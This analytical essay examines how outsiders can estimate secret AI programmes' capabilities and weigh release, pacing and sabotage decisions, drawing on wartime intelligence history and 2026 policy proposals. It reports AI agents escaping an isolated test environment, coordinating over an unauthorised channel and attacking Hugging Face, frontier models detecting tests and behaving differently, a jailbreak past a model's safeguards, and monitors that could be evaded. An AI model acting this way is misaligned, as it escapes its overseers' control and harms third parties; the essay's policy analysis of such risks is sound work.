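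The radioactive dust of September 1949 was convincing because only a nuclear explosion could have produced that mixture of elements, and its known decay rates dated the explosion. A successful intrusion or a well-planned operation carries no comparable signature or serial number that ties it to a model of a certain capability. Data centres do leave physical traces, but like the calcium from Bitterfeld, these show that a programme is consuming a lot of resources, and analysts still have to decide whether to believe what that implies.

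Flyorov's method is weaker now. Before the war, physicists normally published whatever they found, so a sudden silence needed an explanation. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. If a group of AI researchers stopped publishing, they might have joined a classified programme or a company with stricter rules on publication.

The most promising evidence is an object that outsiders can test. Suppose an army captures two enemy drones whose software carries build dates in March and September. Its engineers could test both programs on the same 1,000 images of vehicles. If the older program identified 800 correctly and the newer 900, they would have two dated results on one scale, which is the minimum for measuring pace. They could also estimate the disclosure lag by comparing the build dates with the dates of capture, as the tank analysts did with dated parts.

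This would work only for models small enough to run on the drone. A classified programme's most capable models would stay in its data centres, where an enemy could test them only by stealing the weights or gaining access to the system. The drones' owner could also encrypt the software or make it erase itself on capture. The two scores would measure how fast the drone software was improving, which might depend more on how often the army updated it than on progress in its laboratories.

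Malware is easier to obtain, because it has to run on the victim's computer. A new technique in the code would show that its makers had at least that capability by a certain date, as it did with Flame. It would not show whether a person or a model had found the technique, and experts might take years to recognise it if they did not yet know what to look for, as happened with DES.

These cases probably make secret programmes look easier to discover than they are. Historians can study GCHQ's invention only because GCHQ chose to announce it, and Biopreparat only because its staff defected and the Soviet Union collapsed.

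## Hiding a capability and exaggerating one

German factories numbered their tanks for their own convenience, and their managers did not know that analysts in London were reading the numbers. If they had known, they could have skipped a few thousand numbers to look stronger, or started a new series to look weaker. A government with a classified AI programme knows that rivals are watching, so it can influence what they see. It might avoid using a capability to keep it secret, or use it and credit the results to something else. It might also pretend to have a capability it lacks.

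Moderate deception can make a result worthless as evidence. Suppose a rival's programme is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a given year, a strong programme has an 80% chance of producing an impressive result and a weak one has a 20% chance. An observer who sees such a result should put the chance of a strong programme at 80%. But if strong programmes hide half of their results and weak ones stage enough fakes to double their rate, both show an impressive result 40% of the time. Seeing one then leaves the observer's estimate at 50%, where it started.

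### How the Allies protected Ultra

Hinsley's *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) discusses Ultra, the Allies' codename for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. If Germany had discovered that the Allies were reading its messages, it could have changed its ciphers and cut off this intelligence. The Allies therefore had to act on Ultra without letting their successes reveal it.

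In November 1941 the British sank two convoys that were taking fuel oil and military supplies to Rommel's army in North Africa. Decrypted messages had given the convoys' exact routes and timings, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill worried that a naval signal from Malta with details of a convoy might reveal the codebreaking. Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, reassured him that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which naturally matched the decrypts. An enemy who intercepted the signal would have had good reason to think an aircraft had found the ships.

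The British often sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" a ship whose position they already knew. This worked so well that Axis commanders suspected there were about 400 Allied submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance fleet on Malta. In fact there were 25 submarines and, at times, as few as three aircraft. By hiding their skill at codebreaking, the British led the enemy to overestimate the size of their navy and air force.

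The disguise limited when the Allies could attack. If bad weather kept the aircraft on the ground, an attack would have had no innocent explanation, so the safest way to protect Ultra was to let the ships pass. The Allies also used special liaison units at field headquarters to control who could see the decrypts.

Another disguise misled the Allies' own commanders. At first, British officials passed Ultra off as reports from a secret agent. The historian Ralph Bennett claims that generals gave it little attention because they had learned to distrust agents. The London Review of Books' review of his book, *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, disputes his wider claim that the Allies were slow to recognise Ultra's importance, but accepts that officials used the cover story. An intelligence agency that credited an AI model's findings to an informant would risk the same problem. Its analysts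 could not learn how far to trust the model, and an overseer who saw only their reports would underestimate how much the agency relied on it.

### Why a valuable secret may leave few results

Each use of a secret capability brings some gain but may also expose it. Ignoring other costs, it makes sense to use the capability only if:

gain from this use > chance of exposure × future value of the secret

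Suppose a state has a secret way into a rival's networks. It could run ten operations this year, worth 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 points, each with a 10% chance of exposing the secret. If the secret is worth 100 points in future use, the expected loss from each operation is 10 points, so the state runs only the eight operations worth more than that. If war then becomes more likely and the secret's future value rises to 300, the expected loss rises to 30 points and the state runs only four. Outsiders would have half as many chances to notice the capability at a time when it had become more important.

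Improvements do not always lead to fewer observable results. If a better model makes every operation three times as valuable, now and in future, the value of acting now and the value of holding back for later both triple, so the number of operations stays the same. If the model can easily find new software flaws, each flaw becomes replaceable and the state can use them more freely. Secrets that would be hard to replace are the most likely to leave no trace.

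Holding back also limits the harm a hidden capability can do. In the example, the ten operations are worth 275 points in total. The state gives up 15 points if it runs only eight operations, and 105 points, or 38%, if it runs only four. A rival that sees no sign of a powerful capability may still be facing one, but it is not yet suffering much from it.

That is less comforting if the owner is saving the capability for a crisis. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. AI research is another exception, since it benefits the programme without revealing anything.

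### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his country's missile production. The supposed lead became known as the missile gap, and some experts feared that the Soviet Union could use it to blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

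The gap actually favoured the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites a 1961 American intelligence estimate, later revealed by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40.

Khrushchev's boasts were one cause of the alarm. Another was that officials sidelined the views of the US Army and Navy, which had disagreed with the higher estimates. The government then kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years, so the public could not easily learn that the alarm had been false. Meanwhile, the United States hurried to build its own missiles. The Bulletin argues that this rush brought forward the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

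A bluff about AI might last longer than one about missiles. Analysts can photograph launch sites and count missiles, but Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI has no such visible indicators. Much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin, warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to match something unachievable. To fake an advance, a government could present human experts' work as a model's, or show one success and hide 50 failures.

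Observers can guard against this by choosing the test themselves. If a state claims that its model can find flaws in any software, a rival could supply a new program and ask for results within an hour. A state with a real capability might still refuse, because passing would reveal what it could do. Even honest testing has limits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

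### The German bomb

Observers can also overestimate a rival that is not bluffing. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no access to intelligence on the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what American scientists knew. His warning also supported his case for speeding up the American work.

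That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, his advisers thought that a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. The Germans also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Each side had judged the other largely by what it knew of its own work, so the Americans raised a false alarm about Germany and the Germans missed the threat from the United States.

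The false alarm was also slow to end. By late 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he would not consider the matter settled while reports of German raw materials and early scientific interest remained unexplained. In November, after studying captured documents and laboratories, an Allied scientific mission found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one soon. Groves apparently wanted still more proof, which came only with the German collapse in spring 1945.

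Critics of the American decision to race for the atomic bomb can be accused of hindsight, because a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify a large effort. The Bulletin agrees that the scientists were right to start in 1942, but argues that better intelligence might have made the race unnecessary. The project consumed 0.4% of American economic output in 1944, and its secrets helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. The case for continuing became much weaker as the evidence about Germany improved, but by then the project had momentum and Japan was a possible target.

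### Is China racing?

Some people think Western observers are now making a similar mistake about Chinese AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest it is trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit from lighter regulation if officials fear China.

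This is good reason to distrust some of the people telling the story, but it does not show that they are wrong. China's public behaviour is also weak evidence about a covert project, which its leaders would avoid discussing. Rendall and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn that the story could be self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though there is a race, China's leaders may feel they have to join one.

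Overestimating China's capability is a different error from misreading its intentions. In 2022 the Bulletin dismissed warnings of an "AI gap", citing American and allied strength in chips, research and talent. Less than three years later, the quality of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. Western observers have erred in both directions, much as American analysts did when they overestimated the German bomb project and then underestimated the Soviet one.

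### Sabotage as a deterrent

Errors of this kind would matter most if states were prepared to attack each other's AI projects, as they would be under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes. A state might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would have to act before its rival succeeded.

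The main trigger would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state that achieved this might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. Its rivals would know this, and their threat to stop the state should discourage it from trying.

For that to work, rivals have to see the bid in time. If they can attack only a project they have noticed, then:

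chance that the bid succeeds = 1 − (chance that rivals see it in time × chance that sabotage works)

Suppose that sabotage works 90% of the time and that the project would otherwise succeed. If rivals have a 90% chance of detecting the project in time, its chance of success is 19%. If they have only a 30% chance, its chance of success rises to 73%. The rivals' cyberweapons and missiles are just as good in the second case, but a government that expects to hide its project has little reason to fear them.

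The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their AI capabilities. In a commentary for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold suggests that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. Khrushchev bluffed in the other direction because he thought looking strong would deter his enemies, but under MAIM, looking strong invites an attack. An observer would need to know which the rival feared more, looking weak or being sabotaged, before adjusting an estimate of its capabilities upwards or downwards.

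Arnold adds that the United States and China would not see each other's progress equally well. The United States has at least a dozen frontier developers, many with poor security, while Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models. Spying could increase tension, because the methods a state uses to monitor a rival's progress also let it steal the rival's research.

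Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened states might attack anyway, but deterrence still fails if a state can pursue superintelligence undetected. They also argue that MAIM would encourage states to accept inspections and to check where AI chips are, since both sides would prefer some visibility to an all-out race. If a rival heavily protected its project and refused to be transparent, others could take that as confirmation of hostile intent.

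Ordinary classified programmes would fail this test too. They all refuse outside inspection, and a sensible government would protect any powerful model from theft. Heavy security might show that a project was valuable, but not that its owner was seeking dominance.

Timing is an even harder problem for MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full automation could let the leader pull away quickly. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to respond before automated research produces superintelligence. MAIM needs both claims to hold, because progress must be fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one but slow enough for spies to notice it, analysts to agree and leaders to act.

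Other critics doubt the threat itself. MIRI questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. RAND researchers argue that a state might carry on because giving up its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could push even a determined state towards less dangerous methods and would make it spend resources on protection. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, but think either might take the risk if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. Visibility therefore affects whether the threat is believable as well as whether it comes in time.

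### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm can waste money, start a race or lead to an attack on a harmless project. A missed warning can leave a state at the mercy of a rival, or allow a reckless project to lose control of its AI. Which error is worse depends largely on what the observer would do in response. If p is the probability that the threat is real, a response is worthwhile when:

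p > harm if the alarm is false / (benefit if the threat is real + harm if the alarm is false)

The table uses invented values to compare four responses:

| Response | Benefit if the threat is real | Harm if the alarm is false | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Strengthen cyber defences | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Secretly sabotage the project | 60 | 60 | 50% |
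| Bomb its data centres | 80 | 720 | 90% |

In the earlier example of a year's surveillance, a single alarm raised the analyst's estimate to 33%. With these values, even such a poor estimate would justify asking for an explanation and improving defences, because those responses need few resources and can be reversed. It would not justify sabotage.

Groves's reasoning in 1944 shows how this can go wrong. If leaders treat the harm from a missed warning as practically unlimited, the threshold falls almost to zero, and no realistic amount of reassuring evidence can change their minds. But a false alarm could also be catastrophic. An attack on a nuclear power might start a nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead states to neglect safety and lose control of superintelligence. Leaders therefore cannot justify a strike by considering only the harm from a missed warning.

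Better visibility would reduce both errors but might create a different danger. Kreps argues that uncertainty causes more miscalculation than capability does, so fast and fairly open progress could be safer than a long period of secrecy. Drexler worries that clarity could provoke an attack if a state became certain it was losing and saw defeat as a threat to its existence. He favours verifying limits on weapons without revealing how they work, which would reassure rivals but not show them exactly who was ahead.

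States can also try to limit the harm from mistakes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) suggests making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. A state that can absorb a shock has less reason to attack on weak evidence and more time to recover from a missed warning. Resilience would help much less if superintelligence let its owner overpower everyone else, but leaders would have to judge how likely that was before it happened.

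## Using such estimates to control wider deployment

An estimate too weak to justify sabotage may still be good enough for deciding who gets to use a model. Holding a model back for three months does far less harm than bombing a data centre, and officials can reverse the decision if they are wrong.

Governments could use estimates of secret programmes to decide whether to let a capability spread from the programme that developed it to other agencies, allies, companies or the public. They could also decide how fast to let civilian AI advance, given what secret programmes at home or abroad seem to have.

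Whether to release a model more widely is the easier decision, partly because the programme's owner has the model and can test it, although allies and legislators may have to rely on what the owner tells them. It is also clear how the evidence should affect the decision, since the more dangerous a model probably is, the stronger the case against wider release.

Evidence about a rival's programme can support opposite policies. Suppose Washington concludes that China probably has a secret model well ahead of the public frontier. It could slow its own companies and propose talks, because dangerous AI is closer than it had thought, or it could tell the companies to hurry. To choose between these policies, Washington would need more than the estimate. It would also have to judge whether an accident or defeat by a rival would be worse, and which of them a slowdown would make less likely.

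### How likely the danger has to be

The earlier rule for responding to an alarm also works for releasing a model. Let p be the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, F the cost of holding back a harmless model (a false alarm) and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one (a miss). Restriction is the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be seven times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%.

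Suppose an agency has used a model in secret for a year and now wants to share it. Officials initially put the chance that the model would sometimes attack systems nobody had asked it to attack at 20%. They have since seen no sign of this on five occasions when it might have happened. The earlier calculation for updating on an absence of evidence applies unchanged. If they had a 15% chance of noticing the problem each time, their estimate falls to about 10% and they should release the model. With only a 7.5% chance of noticing it, the estimate falls to about 14%, and they should not release the model.

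The model and its record are the same in both cases. The decision depends on the assumed chance of detection, and changes at about 10.6% per occasion. An official who wanted the model released could get that result by assuming 11%, and nobody could easily prove that the true figure was 10%.

On these numbers, though, choosing wrongly would not cost much. At 10%, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.7F (10% of 7F) and restricting it 0.9F (90% of F). At 14%, the figures are 0.98F and 0.86F. The size of M matters more, and it depends on who would receive the model. The ratios in this table are invented:

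| Who would receive the model | M as a multiple of F | Restrict above | If p is 10% | If p is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cleared agency | 2 | 33% | Release | Release |
| An allied government | 4 | 20% | Release | Release |
| Customers of a service the owner can shut off | 7 | 12.5% | Release | Restrict |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | 30 | 3% | Restrict | Restrict |

This is a good argument for releasing a model in stages. A second agency's use gives officials more chances to notice a problem while they can still withdraw the model. Twenty uneventful occasions would lower the estimate to about 1%, which is low enough even for the last row. This holds only if the occasions are independent, which they are not if every agency uses the model for the same routine work.

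### The June order and the August measures

The US government made a release decision of this kind in June 2026. Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted companies and Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to everyone else. On 12 June, Anthropic shut down access to both because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, writes that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government.

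A jailbreak was serious for Fable 5 because its safeguards were the main reason for thinking it could be released to the public. But whether the jailbreak justified the order depends on what it let people do that they couldn't already do with other models. To check this, an outsider would need the jailbreak and the results of the government's tests, but publishing either could help the attackers the order was supposed to stop.

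A false alarm also harmed more than Anthropic's sales, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that NSA officials have argued that finding and fixing flaws in American military systems would be much harder without Mythos. By August, Anthropic had released a newer version, Fable 5.1, so officials had evidently come to accept models of this kind on some terms.

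The government was even less open about what it did next. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. In early August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

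Secrecy is easier to defend for the details of a safeguard than for its existence. Publishing exactly how a monitoring system works could help someone evade it, but announcing that a company has agreed to run one reveals little. If the government publishes neither, legislators without access cannot tell whether the measures are strict, and companies outside the talks cannot know what standard they will have to meet. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and classifying the tests when commercial models are reviewed, and that approach would work here too. Officials could also announce which kind of harm they feared and whether independent testers had reproduced the problem.

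### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei wants Congress to set rules for such decisions, and in June proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, with compulsory technical tests for frontier models. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

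His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that this might require antitrust waivers, since competitors would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want China to use the delay to overtake. He also backed restrictions on chip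 exports and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements of a federal law, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
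- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one.
- Embedded evaluators would check that companies followed the rules.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The law would either cap the computing power spent on improving capabilities or forbid companies to go beyond set capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option.

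Anthropic has adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

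The duties Amodei describes fall on AI companies. A law limited to those duties would cover the models that OpenAI and Google sell to the Pentagon, unless Congress added an exemption, but not a frontier model that the government trained in its own laboratories. It could also miss further training on classified data. If an agency retrained a company's model after it had passed its tests, the agency would be using a version that had not been through those tests.

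The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed at the end of September, is also about companies. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing.

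The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Counting xAI as part of SpaceX, only four of the eight companies in the May agreements on the Pentagon's classified networks signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

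### What the critics say

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in that position could benefit from rules that preserve its lead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, a practice known as regulatory capture.

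This objection is stronger against voluntary pacing than against the November proposal, which would give the decisions to a public agency. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. But the problem Karpf raises also applies to classified programmes. A company that holds back a model loses sales, while strangers suffer much of the harm if it releases a dangerous one. An intelligence agency that gives up a hacking tool loses operations, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it keeps the tool. Both would tend to count F in full and M only in part, which makes the threshold too high.

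thezvi supports most of the proposal but doubts that it would have teeth. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and told readers little. He argues that Anthropic has already shown that it can write one document for the law and another for its own use. He also thinks that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Classified programmes have stronger reasons for withholding information, and legal powers to do it.

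Others think pacing is too weak. Safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do so.

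### OpenAI's common limits

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

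According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They also give governments no specific role. Standards agreed between AI companies would not bind a government laboratory, because it would not be a party to them.

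OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss. This measure works poorly for classified programmes because later training does not change the pretraining loss. An agency could train a commercial model further on secret data and make it much better at planning cyberattacks without appearing to get any closer to the limit.

The measure also does not show which capabilities to worry about. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new ones may appear when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they would be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. A regulator would know exactly how close the model was to that range but would have no good estimate of p or M.

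### A pause that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company also complains of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

Rivals have the same trouble checking OpenAI. A company that stops a training run can use the chips to answer customers' questions or run safety experiments, so its data centre may draw as much power as before. A pause can also be partial. Anthropic continued smaller research projects while it delayed pretraining, and Amodei expects those projects to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

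A waiting period is even harder to detect, because the company stops only one use of one model. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 120 days and uses each to help build the next. It gains 26 AECI points a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace. If each generation takes longer by the full length of the wait, the effects are:

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Points gained in a year | Shortfall after a year |
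|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 26 | 0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 23.3 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 14.9 | 11.1 |

These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait. The score of even a widely tested public model can be wrong by about four points. After a year, outsiders with only published scores could not tell whether a company had kept to its 14-day wait. A wait of 60 or 90 days should be visible, unless something else changed the company's pace at the same time.

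Embedded evaluators could easily check a 14-day wait from the company's records of which models its researchers had used. Outsiders watching a classified programme would have neither such records nor regular scores, and might miss even a 90-day wait. They could therefore put little trust in a defence ministry's promise to slow down unless they had an inspector inside the programme.

### Bans, a treaty and a hotline

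The most restrictive American proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

Supporters of a ban in effect treat M as so large that almost any probability of disaster justifies restriction, which means they do not need to estimate the danger of each new model. The government would still have to find out whether anyone was breaking the law, and for secret work it would have to rely on the same imperfect signals as before. A ban that applied only to companies would leave defence laboratories free to build models that were illegal for OpenAI to build. If the ban also covered the government, someone with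 the right clearances would have to inspect the government's own programmes.

A treaty has an advantage here because it binds states, whose duties can cover their armed forces as well as their companies. In 2025, researchers drafted an agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. They conceded that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. A defence ministry would object strongly to both. But it would be hard to persuade either side to accept a treaty that left out military laboratories, since each would suspect the other of moving its best researchers into them.

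Reciprocal warning requires much less. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his November essay. The hotline would be especially valuable if it covered classified programmes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could explain what had happened. If agents from a secret American programme escaped and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would probably assume that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick call explaining the escape could prevent retaliation, and both governments would have good reason to want the call to be believed.

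A hotline would be much less useful for finding out what the other side has. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that China has a secret advanced model, and that China, if asked, would always deny it if it had no such model and would deny it 95% of the time if it did. A denial would then lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%. An incident report is more informative because it shows that a state has a system capable of causing that incident. States may hesitate to report incidents for the same reason.

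### Should military developers face the same limits?

The best argument for equal limits is that the danger does not depend on who owns the model. Agents that escape from a military laboratory can do as much damage as agents that escape from a company, and fewer outsiders could notice the warning signs. Exempting military programmes would also allow a company that had reached a civilian limit to continue under a defence contract, then apply what it had learned to its commercial models.

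Equal limits on military and commercial AI would be hard to enforce equally. A regulator that tested every classified model and published the results would reveal what the armed forces could do, but a regulator with no access to those models could not enforce the limits. Limits on the military might also be partly unnecessary as long as the Pentagon buys its models from companies, because slowing those companies would slow the Pentagon too, except where it improved the models itself.

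A second possibility is to exempt classified programmes from the public process but have cleared inspectors apply the same thresholds. Amodei's comparison with aviation fits this arrangement better than it fits equal limits, since the FAA certifies civil aircraft and the US armed forces certify their own. Inspectors would report to Congress and could publish whether a programme had complied without publishing its scores.

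The exemption would need to end when the model left the programme. An agency could not pass the model to police forces, allies or companies until it met the civilian standard for that group of users. The same rule should apply to any new model trained on its outputs, or the capability could spread through distillation while the original stayed secret.

Even so, an exemption could be unfair to companies that decline defence work on ethical grounds, because they would fall behind if defence work allowed faster development. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that interventions should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries. Inspectors would therefore have to apply the civilian waiting periods to development under defence contracts, while letting the armed forces use finished models without delay.

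Opponents of any slowdown argue that rivals will not wait. Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times dismissed the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief was also unpersuaded in September. Hindustan Times reports that a recently departed US official compared completely stopping the use of Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

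That comparison is fair for a ban on using Mythos, but Amodei's proposals would let the NSA go on using it. The NSA is testing the model on American military networks and searching for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Companies would wait before using their newest models to build better ones, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up Mythos.

How long the United States could accept such a wait depends on its lead. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work, although 64% of Americans in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast. *America First* describes America as the only country that can produce a frontier model, and so questions whether it needs China's agreement.

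ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at nine months. If a 60-day wait cut American progress by a third and Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would gain four months a year and draw level in two years and three months. They might take longer, because they rely partly on copying American work. But if China also had a secret model six months ahead of its public ones, the real lead would be three months, and Chinese developers would close it in nine months. A government could begin the wait under either estimate, but it would need to review the decision within a few months and keep looking for a secret programme in the meantime.
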